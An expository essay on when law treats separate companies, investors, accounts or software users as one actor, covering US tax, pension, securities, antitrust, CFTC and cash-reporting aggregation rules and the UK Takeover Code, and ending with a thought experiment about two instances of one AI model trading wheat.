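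### Splitting the allowance

In 1978, Congress replaced the surtax exemption with five tax rates that rose with profit, and a controlled group had to share one set of the lower brackets. Before 2018, *26 USC 1561* also made the group share a $40,000 exemption from the minimum tax. The 2017 tax law set a single 21 percent rate for companies, so there were no brackets left to share.

Section 1561 of the Internal Revenue Code now governs one allowance, the amount of profit a company may keep without having to justify it. Beyond that amount, a company that hoards profit so that its shareholders can avoid tax on dividends may owe a penalty tax. A controlled group shares a single allowance of $250,000, or $150,000 if any member is one of certain service companies. The members divide it equally unless Treasury regulations permit another split, so in a group of five with a $250,000 allowance, each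 company gets $50,000.

The law determines group membership on 31 December, but a company sold on the 30th still counts if it belonged to the group for at least half of the days before 31 December that year. A company that joined in the last few weeks does not count. A company that would belong to two groups at once counts in only one, so it does not have to share an allowance with both.

The sharing rule now affects far more money under section 179 of the code, which lets a business deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year of purchase instead of over many years. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) sets the maximum deduction for 2026 at $2,560,000. That maximum falls by one dollar for each dollar of equipment the business buys above $4,090,000 that year. The maximum for 2027 is $2,640,000, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *IRS announces higher standard deductions for 2027*.

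The U.S. Code treats the members of a controlled group as one taxpayer for this deduction. If three separate companies each buy $2 million of equipment in 2026, each can deduct the full amount, for a total of $6 million. If they are a group, their combined purchases exceed the threshold by $1,910,000, which reduces the maximum deduction to $650,000 for all three together. The group can deduct less both because its members share one limit and because their combined purchases reduce it. Members also cannot create deductions by selling equipment to one another, because purchases from a fellow member do not qualify (The Tax Adviser, 2013).

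Under section 179, a parent and subsidiary count as a group if the parent owns more than 50 percent of the subsidiary, instead of 80 percent. Brother-sister companies count as a group only if they pass both the 80 and the 50 percent tests. Ana's bakery and café, which share an allowance under section 1561, can therefore each claim a full section 179 deduction.

Treasury regulations let the group give the whole section 179 deduction to one member or split it however the members like, as long as no company claims more than it spent. An equal split would be simpler, but it can leave part of the allowance with a company that can't use it. The same problem can arise when a company divides a budget equally among AI agents. In 1975, Vogel's companies similarly assigned their one surtax exemption entirely to the popcorn business.

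S corporations are small companies whose shareholders pay the tax on the profits directly. In a 2013 letter, the IRS took the view that they are not "component members" of a group, so each may use the full section 179 limit, as The Tax Adviser reports. However, the limit also applies to each shareholder, so someone who owned all three companies in the example through S corporations could deduct at most $2,560,000 personally. That is still almost four times what an ordinary controlled group could deduct.

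### Doctors, partnerships and pensions

American employers get tax advantages for a pension plan only if the plan does not favour highly paid staff too much. A business owner could try to get a generous pension without paying for everyone else's by working for one company and employing the staff through another. In 1974 Congress responded with sections 414(b) and 414(c) of the tax code, which count everyone who works for a controlled group, or for partnerships and other businesses under common control, as employees of a single employer. The plan must then meet the tests for this combined workforce (ThinkAdvisor, 2024).

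The Vogel decision also narrowed pension law, because the Treasury's pension regulations had used the same 80 percent test. A Treasury decision in Tax Notes changed those regulations to match the Court's reading, for plan years going back to September 1974.

By then some doctors had found an easier way to leave staff out of their pension plans. In *Thomas Kiddie, M.D., Inc. v. Commissioner* (1978), a doctor worked for his own corporation, which held half of a partnership that employed the support staff. The corporation's pension plan left the staff out. The IRS argued that the plan had to include them, but the Tax Court held that owning half of the partnership did not give the corporation control of it, so the partnership's staff did not count as the corporation's. In *Garland v. Commissioner* (1979), which involved a similar arrangement, the IRS asked the court to look beyond the ownership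 percentages. The court refused, reasoning that sections 414(b) and (c) were the only tests Congress had provided for combining the employees of related businesses.

Congress responded in 1980 with what is now section 414(m), which covers "affiliated service groups". It groups a professional corporation with a partnership if the corporation is a partner and regularly works with the partnership in serving clients or patients. There is no minimum share, so a doctor can't avoid this by cutting a 50 percent interest to 10 percent. The section also covers outside companies that do work employees in that field have traditionally done, if highly paid people from the practice own at least 10 percent of the company.

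An owner could still avoid these rules by owning no part of the company that employed the staff. A doctor could dismiss the nurses, have a leasing company hire them, and lease them back. Section 414(n), enacted in 1982, treats such workers as employees of the business that uses them once they have worked there nearly full-time for a year. Since 1996 the rule has applied only if that business also directs or controls their work. It makes an exception if the leasing company provides a sufficiently good pension of its own. In 1984 Congress added section 414(o), which lets the Treasury write regulations against avoidance through separate organisations, employee leasing or "other arrangements".

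Congress largely reversed its approach in twenty years. It gave up judging motives in 1964 because fixed percentages were easier to apply, but by 1984 it was asking the Treasury to stop avoidance in whatever form it appeared. The controlled-group rules still rest on percentages, which an honest owner can check easily. Percentages failed worst where owners could get below the threshold without giving anything up. An owner who gives an outsider 21 percent of a company earning $100,000 a year, to save $6,500 in surtax, usually loses more than he saves. But two doctors who already share a practice equally give up nothing by having the partnership hire the receptionist. Starting one more AI subagent also takes little money or effort, which is a reason to expect trouble from any rule that depends on how a user has arranged the agents.

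### From a shared allowance to a shared debt

Members of a controlled group divide an allowance, so each gets less. Pension law also makes them liable for one another's pension debts. If a company ends its pension plan without enough money to pay the promised benefits, the company and every member of its controlled group are jointly and severally liable to the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal agency that insures pensions. The agency may demand the full shortfall from any of them. If a failed company leaves a $10 million shortfall, its one financially healthy sister company can owe all $10 million, even if it never employed anyone in the plan. This liability is much broader than under the health-coverage rule, where each firm owes only its own payment.

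A related debt, called withdrawal liability, arises when an employer leaves an underfunded pension plan that covers many employers in one industry. The employer owes its share of the shortfall. All "trades or businesses" under common control count as a single employer for this purpose, so the plan can pursue a wealthy parent when the employer is bankrupt. Common control again means 80 percent ownership between parent and subsidiary.

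Two investment funds run by the private equity firm Sun Capital tested that limit in a long dispute with a New England Teamsters pension fund. One investment fund bought 70 percent of Scott Brass, a metals company, and the other bought 30 percent. Scott Brass stopped contributing to the pension plan in 2008 and went bankrupt, and the pension fund claimed about $4.5 million from the two investment funds.

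In 2013 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit ruled that the fund with 70 percent could be a "trade or business" and not just a passive investor. Its managers had been closely involved in running Scott Brass, and Scott Brass's payments to them reduced the fund's own management fees. But neither fund owned 80 percent. The pension fund argued that the buyers had split the shares to avoid liability, and that the court should ignore the split under a law against such transactions. The judges declined because ignoring the split would not reveal an 80 percent purchase, and they would have had to invent one.

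The case then depended on whether the two funds had acted as partners, without saying so, when they bought the company. If they had, the partnership owned all of Scott Brass and both funds were liable. A district judge found in 2016 that they were partners, since they had planned the purchase together under common management. The First Circuit reversed in 2019 because the funds had disclaimed any partnership, kept separate accounts, filed separate tax returns and had mostly different investors. The court was also reluctant to impose a large liability on investors when neither Congress nor the pension agency had clearly called for it.

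The two funds look much the same from the pension plan's side, since the same firm ran both and together they owned the whole company. But limited partners in the smaller fund might fairly say that they never agreed to be responsible for the larger one, and Brennan had raised much the same concern about Crain. A wrong grouping costs more here than it does with an allowance, because a member can owe millions for someone else's promises instead of losing a fraction of a tax break. The 2013 ruling still applies to a single fund that buys 80 percent or more of a company and takes an active part in running it, and within the First Circuit such a fund risks owing the company's whole pension debt.

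## When does cooperation without common ownership make people one actor?

The judges in the Sun Capital case had to decide whether two funds had become partners without saying so. The same problem comes up in securities law when investors who share no owner seem to be buying or voting shares together. Ownership records can't settle it, so the rules have to define which kinds of cooperation count and what evidence is enough to prove them.

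### The American group rule

Anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a US public company's voting shares must disclose who they are, how much they hold and what they intend. Congress created this duty in the Williams Act of 1968 to warn shareholders that control of their company might soon change. If the rule applied to each buyer separately, five funds could buy 4.9 percent each and hold 24.5 percent between them without disclosing it.

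Section 13(d)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act treats two or more persons as one person, and adds up their shares, when they act as a partnership, syndicate "or other group" to acquire, hold or dispose of a company's securities. SEC Rule 13d-5, which implements the section, also covers groups that form to vote shares. A group may keep buying after it passes 5 percent, but it must publicly disclose its holdings within five business days. The SEC shortened that deadline from ten calendar days in February 2024.

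The members of a group need no written contract. Courts accept an informal understanding and circumstantial evidence of it. But the understanding must concern the company's securities. Two funds that agree to lobby a railway for longer trains are not a group unless they also agree on buying, holding, voting or selling its shares.

The Second Circuit's *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011) shows how much can depend on that distinction. Two hedge funds, TCI and 3G, came to believe in 2006 that new policies, and perhaps new managers, would make the railroad company CSX more valuable. They bought shares and entered into swaps, contracts under which banks paid them what they would have earned by owning more shares. The banks usually bought matching shares to cover themselves. TCI spread its swaps over several banks so that no single bank would buy more than 5 percent and have to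 disclose it. In December 2007 the funds announced that they were a group, and in January 2008 they proposed their own candidates for the board. CSX sued, claiming that the group had formed much earlier.

The trial judge agreed and dated the group to 13 February 2007 at the latest. The two funds already had a relationship through a 3G affiliate's investment in TCI. They had exchanged views about CSX, and 3G had bought shares right after meetings with TCI. Both had prepared for a proxy fight, a contest for shareholders' votes, in the autumn of 2007. The judge concluded that their activities were "products of concerted action".

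The appeals court found this insufficient because the judge had not said that the funds combined for the purpose of acquiring CSX shares, and he had counted the banks' shares along with the funds' own. The shares the funds owned outright first passed 5 percent on 10 April 2007, so a group formed for that purpose would have had to file by 20 April. The court sent the case back for a finding on whether such a group existed by then.

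One of the three appeal judges, Ralph Winter, reviewed the evidence himself and thought that only the funds' relationship and 3G's purchases could support the February date. The relationship gave the funds an opportunity to form a group, but it also gave them a reason to talk often about other things. TCI was telling several funds about its plans at the time, and nothing showed that it was buying shares in step with 3G, so 3G might have heard a good idea and acted on it. The proxy preparations were stronger evidence, but they came more than seven months too late to prove an agreement in February.

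Winter also wanted a clear rule because he thought investors gain little from long lawsuits about states of mind, especially when the information at stake goes stale quickly. That is a fair point against vague tests, but requiring good evidence of an agreement also favours investors who know how to avoid leaving any. The penalty was mild too. The court refused to stop the funds from voting their shares, because the other shareholders had known about the group for about six months before the vote.

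Goldstein (2011), in *CSX Decision Narrows Definition of Section 13(d) Groups*, welcomed the ruling because it reduced the fear that like-minded shareholders could be sued just for talking to each other. He had an interest in the ruling as co-founder of an activist investment firm.

### What the SEC left alone

In 2022 the SEC proposed to bring the text of Rule 13d-5 into line with the statute, which covers people who "act as" a group. The rule covered people who "agree to act together", and dropping the word "agree" would have made it easier to argue that parallel conduct was enough to form a group. The agency also proposed to treat holders of certain cash-settled derivatives as owners of the underlying shares, and to add exemptions for some kinds of cooperation.

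After hearing from investors, the SEC adopted the shorter deadlines in *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023), but not the derivatives rule or most of the changes on groups. It gave guidance on the existing law instead. Shareholders who merely discuss a company and its performance do not form a group. But if a large investor tells others, before the public knows, that it will soon file a disclosure so that they will buy first, and they buy as a direct result, they may have formed a group with it. This can happen even if they promised nothing in return. The SEC also maintained that a group does not require an express agreement.

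That guidance, the statute and the court decisions still leave much to judgement. In February 2025 the SEC (2025) published staff answers on which investors may file a shorter form, which is a separate question from who counts as a group. In July 2026 eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner* still defined ownership to include voting power held indirectly, through a contract or arrangement.

### Presuming concert in the UK

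The UK's Takeover Code, which governs bids for public companies, uses a similar idea. People act in concert if they cooperate, under a formal or informal agreement or understanding, to obtain or consolidate control of a company or to frustrate a bid for it, according to Akin's *Amendments to Concert Party Presumptions in the Takeover Code* (2023). Two funds that agree to buy 3 percent each only as an investment could be a group under American law, but they would not be acting in concert under the Code, because they aren't seeking control or trying to defeat a bid.

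The Takeover Panel, which administers the Code, does not always have to establish that there is an agreement. The Code deems a person to be in concert with its affiliates, and the Panel presumes concert in other listed relationships unless the parties show otherwise. These include a company with its directors and their close relatives, a company with its pension schemes, and a financial adviser with its client. HSF Kramer's *Acting in concert under the UK Takeover Code* (2023) explains that the Panel also presumes that the investment manager of a bidder, or of an investor in a new company set up to make the bid, is in concert with the bidder.

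The Takeover Code's presumption that companies in a group are acting in concert used to cover a company's parent, subsidiaries and fellow subsidiaries, all their "associated" companies, and companies of which any of these was an associate, according to Mondaq's *Takeover Panel consultation on the presumptions of acting in concert*. A 20 percent stake was enough to make a company an associate. In February 2023 the threshold rose to 30 percent, which matches the level at which the Code treats someone as controlling a company. HSF Kramer's *Changes to the Takeover Code* (2023) notes that the Panel now looks at economic interests as well as votes.

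A presumption that parties are acting in concert is deliberately hard to rebut. Baker McKenzie's *Takeover Panel confirms changes to acting in concert definition* quotes the Panel's position that presumptions apply "absent compelling evidence to the contrary". Two sister companies might offer evidence that different people made their decisions and that they had no contact about the shares. If one of the parties buys shares while the presumption applies, the Panel can decide whether to excuse it from the relevant rule, knowing what happened.

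The consequences are much greater than under the American rule. According to Wedlake Bell's *Navigating the Takeover Code*, a person or concert party that reaches 30 percent of a company's votes must make a cash offer for all the remaining shares, and one that already holds between 30 and 50 percent must do so if it buys any more. For example, if three investors each hold 9 percent of a company worth £1 billion and agree to take control of it, their total reaches 30 percent when one of them buys another 3 percent for £30 million. The Code then requires an offer for the other 70 percent, which would cost about £700 million. If the three had not been acting together, the buyer would have held only 12 percent and would not have had to make an offer.

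The UK demands less proof before imposing a heavier duty, but this is easier to defend because investors can consult the Panel before they buy, and the Panel can grant exceptions. In *CSX*, by contrast, whether a group existed in early 2007 was still an open question in July 2011. A presumption does burden the innocent, however. One arm of a large financial firm may buy shares without knowing that another arm holds some, and the Code may still add the two holdings together.

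The British rule is still based on the 2023 definition, although the Panel is considering changes to the accompanying notes. Stephenson Harwood (2026) reports a July 2026 proposal to clarify how the Code treats agreements that stop a shareholder from selling shares but let it buy more.

### Investors who move in parallel

Suppose a well-known activist fund buys 4.9 percent of a company. Other funds notice, or hear a rumour, and buy a few percent each because they expect a campaign to raise the share price. Each knows roughly what the others are doing, but none promises the others anything. Critics call this a "wolf pack". Together the funds can hold as much voting power as a formal group while each stays below the disclosure threshold.

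The argument for treating investors who act alike without an agreement as one actor is that control may shift just as much as if they had agreed. The other shareholders need the same warning, and investors with careful lawyers can avoid a rule that depends on an agreement. The argument against is that independent people often do the same thing for the same reason. When a company reports bad results, thousands of shareholders sell on the same day. Small shareholders also have little influence unless they can talk to each other, so a rule that penalises talking tends to protect managers.

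A Delaware court weighed these arguments when it reviewed a "poison pill" at Williams, an American pipeline company. If any outside investor reaches a set percentage, this takeover defence lets every other shareholder get new shares cheaply, which dilutes the investor's stake so severely that nobody willingly triggers it. *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation* (McCormick, 2021) describes how the board adopted the pill in March 2020, after the pandemic and an oil price war had cut the company's share price by more than half. No particular activist was threatening the company.

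The pill had a 5 percent threshold and counted together anyone "acting in concert". That included people who knowingly acted in parallel, or towards a common goal, in relation to changing or influencing control of the company. Each had to be conscious of what the other was doing and take it into account. The board also needed at least one further sign of concert, and exchanging information or attending meetings could serve as that sign. The company's own directors and officers were exempt when acting in those roles.

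A "daisy chain" clause then grouped together people who acted in concert with the same third person. If shareholders A, B and C each owned 2 percent, and A and B separately acted in parallel with C, the board could add all three stakes for a total of 6 percent, even if A and B had never heard of each other. American tax law, by contrast, attributes shares through only one family link.

Under Delaware law the directors had to show that they faced a legitimate threat and that their response was reasonable in relation to it. They said they wanted to prevent activism in uncertain times, to stop activists from pursuing short-term plans, and to guard against investors who secretly and rapidly build up a stake. McCormick rejected the first two reasons because directors may not assume that shareholders will vote unwisely without their protection. She assumed for the sake of argument that the third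 was legitimate, but still found the pill disproportionate and blocked it.

She called the concert clause the "primary offender", ahead of the unusually low threshold. In her example, two shareholders own 3 percent each. One publicly asks the company for environmental and social initiatives and threatens to run candidates for the board, and the other agrees with the proposal. She concluded that the second could "probably not" discuss it with the board or other shareholders without risking the pill. The directors replied that they would never use the pill that way. She answered that shareholders have to plan around what a board could do, so the clause would silence people even if nobody ever applied it.

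McCormick also drew on the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who had made two objections to such clauses. They argue that words like "parallel" and "influencing" are too vague for investors to know when their holdings will be added together. They also think shareholders ought to respond to one another's views, so even a precise clause that punishes parallel action without agreement rests on a mistake about how companies should work.

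The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in November 2021 in *The Williams Companies, Inc. v. Wolosky* (Valihura, 2021). The decision does not invalidate every clause on parallel conduct, because McCormick objected to an extreme combination of features. She compared the pill with milder designs that scholars had suggested. One also counts consciously parallel investors together, but only above 10 or 15 percent. Another has a threshold of about 5 percent but requires an express agreement, and stops applying once the buyer discloses its stake. Both avoid Williams's combination of a very wide definition of who counts together and a very low limit.

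### Rivals that use the same pricing software

Lawyers borrowed the idea of conscious parallelism from antitrust. Two petrol stations on the same corner can watch each other's signs and charge the same price every day without violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because each decides for itself. Courts look for further evidence of an agreement, such as an exchange of confidential information, or conduct that would make no business sense unless the rival did the same.

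Software can produce a similar result with even less contact. Suppose ten landlords charge $2,000 a month for similar flats, and each buys the same program, which sets rent 2 percent above the average of the other nine. All ten charge $2,040 after one update and about $2,536 after twelve, though no landlord has sent another a message. If only one landlord used the program, that landlord's rent would stop at $2,040 while the others stayed at $2,000, and tenants could go elsewhere. The effect therefore depends on how many rivals use the same rule. Real pricing programs are more complicated and respond to empty flats, which would eventually stop the climb.

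American courts disagree about whether using the same program amounts to an agreement among its users. On one view, each customer has only its own contract with the vendor. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade just by separately licensing the same pricing software. The hotel guests who sued had by then dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, so the court did not rule on it. On the other view, rivals may agree with one another by accepting the same arrangement. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let tenants sue the rent-software company RealPage and a number of landlords. He gave great weight to the claim that each landlord had handed over confidential data knowing that its competitors were doing the same.

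In the Tennessee case, the program allegedly passed private information between rivals, much as a trade association might if it collected everyone's price lists. That is closer to an ordinary conspiracy than ten programs that each read public advertisements.

The US Justice Department brought its own case against RealPage in August 2024, later added several large landlords, and settled with the company in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when its software sets rents and training its models on data from current leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limit rent cuts or align prices between competitors, and a monitor will check compliance, according to ProPublica, which had investigated the company in 2022. Rico (2025) reported for the Associated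 Press that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

The court approved the settlement in May 2026, but MLex describes the approval as final in its headline and preliminary in its summary. Judges have also approved settlements with landlords, including Greystar in March (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026) and LivCor (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). The government told the court that its deal with RealPage fully resolves the problem. Lawyers at Taft, a firm critical of the case, wrote in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that landlords can mostly continue as before.

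These deals leave the central legal question open. Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage accepted its obligations without a trial or a ruling on any issue of fact or law. The deals show that the government most wanted to stop the flow of private data. Many landlords can still use the same program, as long as it stays within the new limits.

California has gone further by statute. Its AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to recommend or align prices, among other things (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic Accountability*). The law covers public as well as private data (Alston & Bird, 2025), so software that only reads advertisements can qualify. A chain that runs its own program in all its shops does not have a common algorithm, because it is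 a single user.

But using such a program is not illegal by itself. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price it recommends. According to Mondaq's *California passes broad limits on common pricing algorithms* (2025), the law therefore probably forbids little that was legal before. The ban on coercion may matter more than this suggests, because a vendor that pressures one landlord to accept its prices could be liable without any proof that landlords agreed among themselves. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) describes this ban as a new basis for liability.

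AB 325 also makes it easier to bring any conspiracy case under California's antitrust statute. Plaintiffs must still allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but according to the California Legislature's analysis, they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Morgan Lewis notes that it is unclear whether federal courts will apply this standard to California claims.

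The change helps plaintiffs get past the first stage of a case, before they have seen the defendants' documents, but they must still prove a conspiracy or coercion later. A tenant who could show only that the landlords used identical software and charged similar rents would probably still lose at trial. Competing landlords whose programs independently apply the same rule to public prices could end up charging the same rents as a cartel. This is the closest case in current law to copies of one AI model reaching the same decision without communicating.

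## When are accounts added up because one person or one strategy runs them?

Landlords do not count as one actor just because they use the same pricing program. US commodity rules go further and can require accounts to be added up because they follow the same strategy, but only if the same person has a stake in them or controls them. Those rules, and the US rules on reporting large cash transactions, depend less on whose name is on an account than on who makes the decisions and whose money is at stake.

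### Ten percent or the power to trade

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a set amount of something, such as wheat, at a fixed price on a later date. A trader who has agreed to buy is "long" and gains if the price rises, while one who has agreed to sell is "short" and gains if it falls. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts a speculator may hold in certain commodities, to prevent the harm excessive speculation can do. The limits apply to net positions, meaning the difference between long and short contracts.

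The regulation in eCFR's *Limits on Positions* requires traders to add to their own positions all those in any account whose trading they control, by power of attorney or otherwise. They must also add all the positions in any account in which they own a stake of 10 percent or more. People who act together under an express or implied agreement count as one person for both tests.

Suppose the limit for wheat is 1,000 contracts (real limits vary by commodity) and Nora is linked to three accounts, all holding long positions.

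| Account | Contracts | Nora's link | Contracts she must count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 400 | Owns it | 400 |
| A client's | 350 | Trades it under a power of attorney | 350 |
| A grain company's | 450 | Owns 12% of the company | 450 |
| Total | 1,200 | | 1,200 |

Each account is below the limit, but together they put Nora 200 contracts over it. Her financial interest is only 454 contracts, made up of her own 400 and 12 percent of the grain company's 450. The client's contracts count because she could use them to push up the price, no matter who keeps the profit. The grain company's contracts count because the rule treats a 10 percent stake as a sign of influence.

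That is a crude sign, because ten shareholders with 10 percent each would all have to count the same 450 contracts, even if none had ever spoken to the company's traders. Asset managers feared this result because their funds often hold such stakes passively, according to Markets Media's *Aggrieved Over Aggregation*.

Sometimes a trader wants the accounts added up, because long and short positions cancel. If a parent is long 1,500 contracts and its subsidiary is short 800, together they are long only 700. The regulation therefore lets a majority-owned subsidiary whose results appear in its parent's financial statements either claim an exemption or have its positions counted in the group's total.

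### Accounts with the same strategy

In 2016 the CFTC added a rule for anyone who holds or controls positions in more than one account or pool with "substantially identical trading strategies". A pool is a fund that combines investors' money to trade futures. Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Position Aggregation Rules* (2016) explains that the trader must add up these positions whatever the size of the stake, but counts only a share of each position in proportion to that stake. The exemptions from the ordinary tests do not apply.

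For example, Omar owns 40 percent of each of three pools. Each pool is long 900 contracts and has a different registered operator. Omar has no role in running the pools, so he normally would not have to count their positions. But if the pools follow the same strategy, he must count 40 percent of each pool's position, or 360 contracts, for a total of 1,080, which is 80 over the limit. Without this rule, an investor could keep increasing a position by buying into more copies of the same fund.

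The rule applies even if the three operators have never communicated. It comes close to treating copies of one trading program as one actor, but it still requires a person who holds or controls more than one of the accounts. Two strangers who buy the same program do not share a limit. The regulation does not define "substantially identical", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a pool that follows the same formula as another but trades a day later.

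CFTC staff have largely suspended the rule in practice. Since August 2017 they have promised not to recommend enforcement unless someone wilfully uses identical accounts to get around the limits. The CFTC letter *Extension of No-Action Relief from Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2022) gives only the staff's view, which does not necessarily represent the Commission's. An investor with an ordinary business reason for holding two identical funds can probably ignore the rule. US tax law once relied on a similar test of motive.

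The staff's promise used to have an expiry date. *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* reports that three trade associations asked for another extension in June 2025. This time the staff extended it until a new Commission rule on the subject takes effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No-Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025). No such rule seemed close in the summer of 2026. The text of the aggregation regulation had not changed since September 2024, and Dechert's *CFTC Publishes Its 2026 Regulatory Priorities Agenda* (2026) lists no proposal on aggregation among the plans most likely to interest asset managers.

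### How companies show that they trade separately

An owner with 10 percent or more of a company does not have to count the company's positions as its own if the two trade independently. Even a parent that owns all of a subsidiary can use this exemption. In 2015, the CFTC proposed opening it to majority owners, according to Katten's *CFTC Modifies Position Limit Aggregation Proposal*.

The owner and the company must meet all five conditions in the table. The regulation lists them without explanation, so the reasons are inferences.

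| Condition | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's trading decisions. | A trader who knows that a sister company is about to buy can join in, and the two then move the price like one large buyer. |
| Each uses a separately developed and independent trading system. | Two desks that run the same program may buy at the same moment without any contact. |
| Each has and enforces written procedures, including separate physical locations, that keep it from getting data about the other's trades. | Outsiders cannot check a promise not to look, but they can inspect locked doors and access records. |
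| They share no employees who control trading decisions. | Someone who decides for both cannot forget one company's plans while trading for the other. |
| Their risk systems do not pass trades or strategy to the people who control the other's trading. | A parent has good reason to monitor the whole group's risk, and its reports could otherwise tell each desk what the other is doing. |

The first and fourth conditions concern who decides and what they know. The second is needed because two honest and isolated desks can still act as one, perhaps without noticing, if they use the same method.

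Besides saving companies work, this exemption makes it less likely that a parent and its subsidiary will coordinate. Without it, the parent would have to find out the subsidiary's positions to count them, which would give the two the information they would need to coordinate. A separate exemption covers owners who would risk breaking the law by sharing such information, but they must file a legal memorandum explaining why and must not already have the information.

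The owner must also file a notice in which a senior officer certifies that the conditions hold. Under the staff's relief, owners can wait until the CFTC or an exchange asks and then file within five business days. They also need to keep only their derivatives trading secret from each other, not all their trading. MFA, a trade association for investment funds, argues that without this relief its members would face large costs for little regulatory benefit. MFA has an obvious interest in the relief, but routine notices from every large owner would indeed include many that nobody had reason to read. With the relief, however, regulators may not hear about a doubtful claim of independence until they already suspect a problem.

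### Hiring someone else to decide

Another exemption covers banks, insurers, fund operators and similar firms that hire outside managers to trade for their clients. If the manager qualifies as an "independent account controller", the firm does not have to add the manager's positions to its own.

The manager must decide on trades without the firm's day-to-day direction, and the firm may keep only the minimum control it needs to meet its duties to clients and supervise the trading. A firm that approved every order would itself be the trader. The manager must also trade independently of the firm's other managers and know nothing of their decisions. Otherwise a firm could get five limits for one plan by hiring five managers who coordinated their trades. The manager must usually be registered with the CFTC, which gives the regulator someone to hold to account.

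If the manager and the firm are affiliates, they must also keep separate locations and trading systems, market those systems separately, and use separate disclosure documents for investors where the law requires such documents. Having to describe each program in its own document would make it harder for a group to sell one program as two.

Under the exemption, the limit applies to each manager, who must keep all the positions he controls, taken together, within it. Suppose a fund hires three independent managers who hold 900 wheat contracts each. The fund does not have to add these up to 2,700, and each manager is under the limit of 1,000. If one of them also holds 200 contracts for another customer, his total is 1,100 and he is over the limit.

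For contracts that end in delivery of physical goods, this exemption does not apply in the "spot month", the period just before delivery. A firm with enough wheat contracts could then demand more wheat than sellers can supply, even if each of its managers bought for innocent reasons.

When several people share control of accounts, CFTC reporting rules for large traders, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, treat the accounts as one if "exactly the same persons" control them day to day. If Ann and Ben run two accounts together, those count as one for reporting, but this provision does not add in a third account that they run with Carl.

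### Cash by or on behalf of one person

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires banks to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a business day. Exceeding that amount is legal, and the only consequence is the report.

The regulation in eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that they add up to more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal do not require a report. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so a customer gains no extra allowance by visiting two of them.

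The word "by" covers deposits that one person makes, and "on behalf of" covers deposits made for one person, whoever makes them. In FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), someone deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later the same day, $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank knows this, it must report $11,000 because the same person made both deposits, even though part of the money belongs to the employer. If two employees had each deposited part of the $11,000 in their employer's account, the bank would also have to add up the deposits, because both were on behalf of the employer.

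Companies with the same owner are harder to judge. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001) concerned a Mr Smith, the main owner of three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines. He regularly used money from one business's account to pay the others' expenses. FinCEN answered that common ownership does not by itself require a bank to add up the businesses' transactions, although it may matter together with other facts.

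The 2012 guidance turned this answer into a presumption that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if one person owns them all. A bank may conclude otherwise if the businesses have the same employees and address, or if one repeatedly pays another's bills or the owner's personal expenses. In FinCEN's example, companies A and B have the same owner and address and constantly mix their money. If an employee of A deposits $6,000 and an employee of B deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank should report a combined $11,000. It should not combine the deposits if it finds the companies independent. Bankers Compliance's *CTRs* quotes 2018 FinCEN guidance that repeats the presumption.

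The CFTC adds a company's positions to those of a 10 percent owner unless an exemption applies, while FinCEN treats even wholly owned companies as separate unless the bank has reason to combine them. As with fund insiders and exporters, the difference makes sense because traders can find out how their own companies work, but a bank knows only what it learns in the ordinary course of business.

An owner who keeps four companies properly separate could send a different employee to deposit $9,000 in cash for each company on the same day, and the bank would probably file no report on the $36,000. This is a gap, although American law makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report.

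The rule also depends on what the bank knows. A similar regulation for casinos, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aggregation*, treats a casino as knowing whatever any employee learns on the job, including from the casino's books and logs. If two cashiers each take $6,000 from the same gambler, the casino may therefore not know the total, but it does once a supervisor reads both entries.

### Two instances of one model

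No regulator has applied the CFTC's five conditions to instances of an AI model, so this thought experiment is the author's own. A parent company owns 30 percent of a grain trader. Each company uses an instance of the same commercial model to decide its wheat trades, and the parent wants to avoid counting the grain trader's positions as its own.

The instances could meet the condition on knowledge if they share no memory, files or messages, because neither would then have any record of the other's trades. Software logs could prove this better than anyone could prove that two human traders never talked. However, each instance might guess what the other will do by working out what it would do itself. The condition covers only knowledge, so it becomes less effective as these guesses improve.

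They could also meet the conditions on procedures and risk systems. The companies could restrict each instance's access to data and run the two in different buildings, although separate buildings do little to isolate software that can send messages anywhere. A supervising agent that read both companies' trades and passed them to both instances would break these conditions.

It is less clear how the condition on shared employees applies. A model is not an employee, so the companies could formally comply by having different people write each instance's instructions and approve its trades. But if the AI really makes the decisions, compliance depends on whether the decision-maker is the instance or the model.

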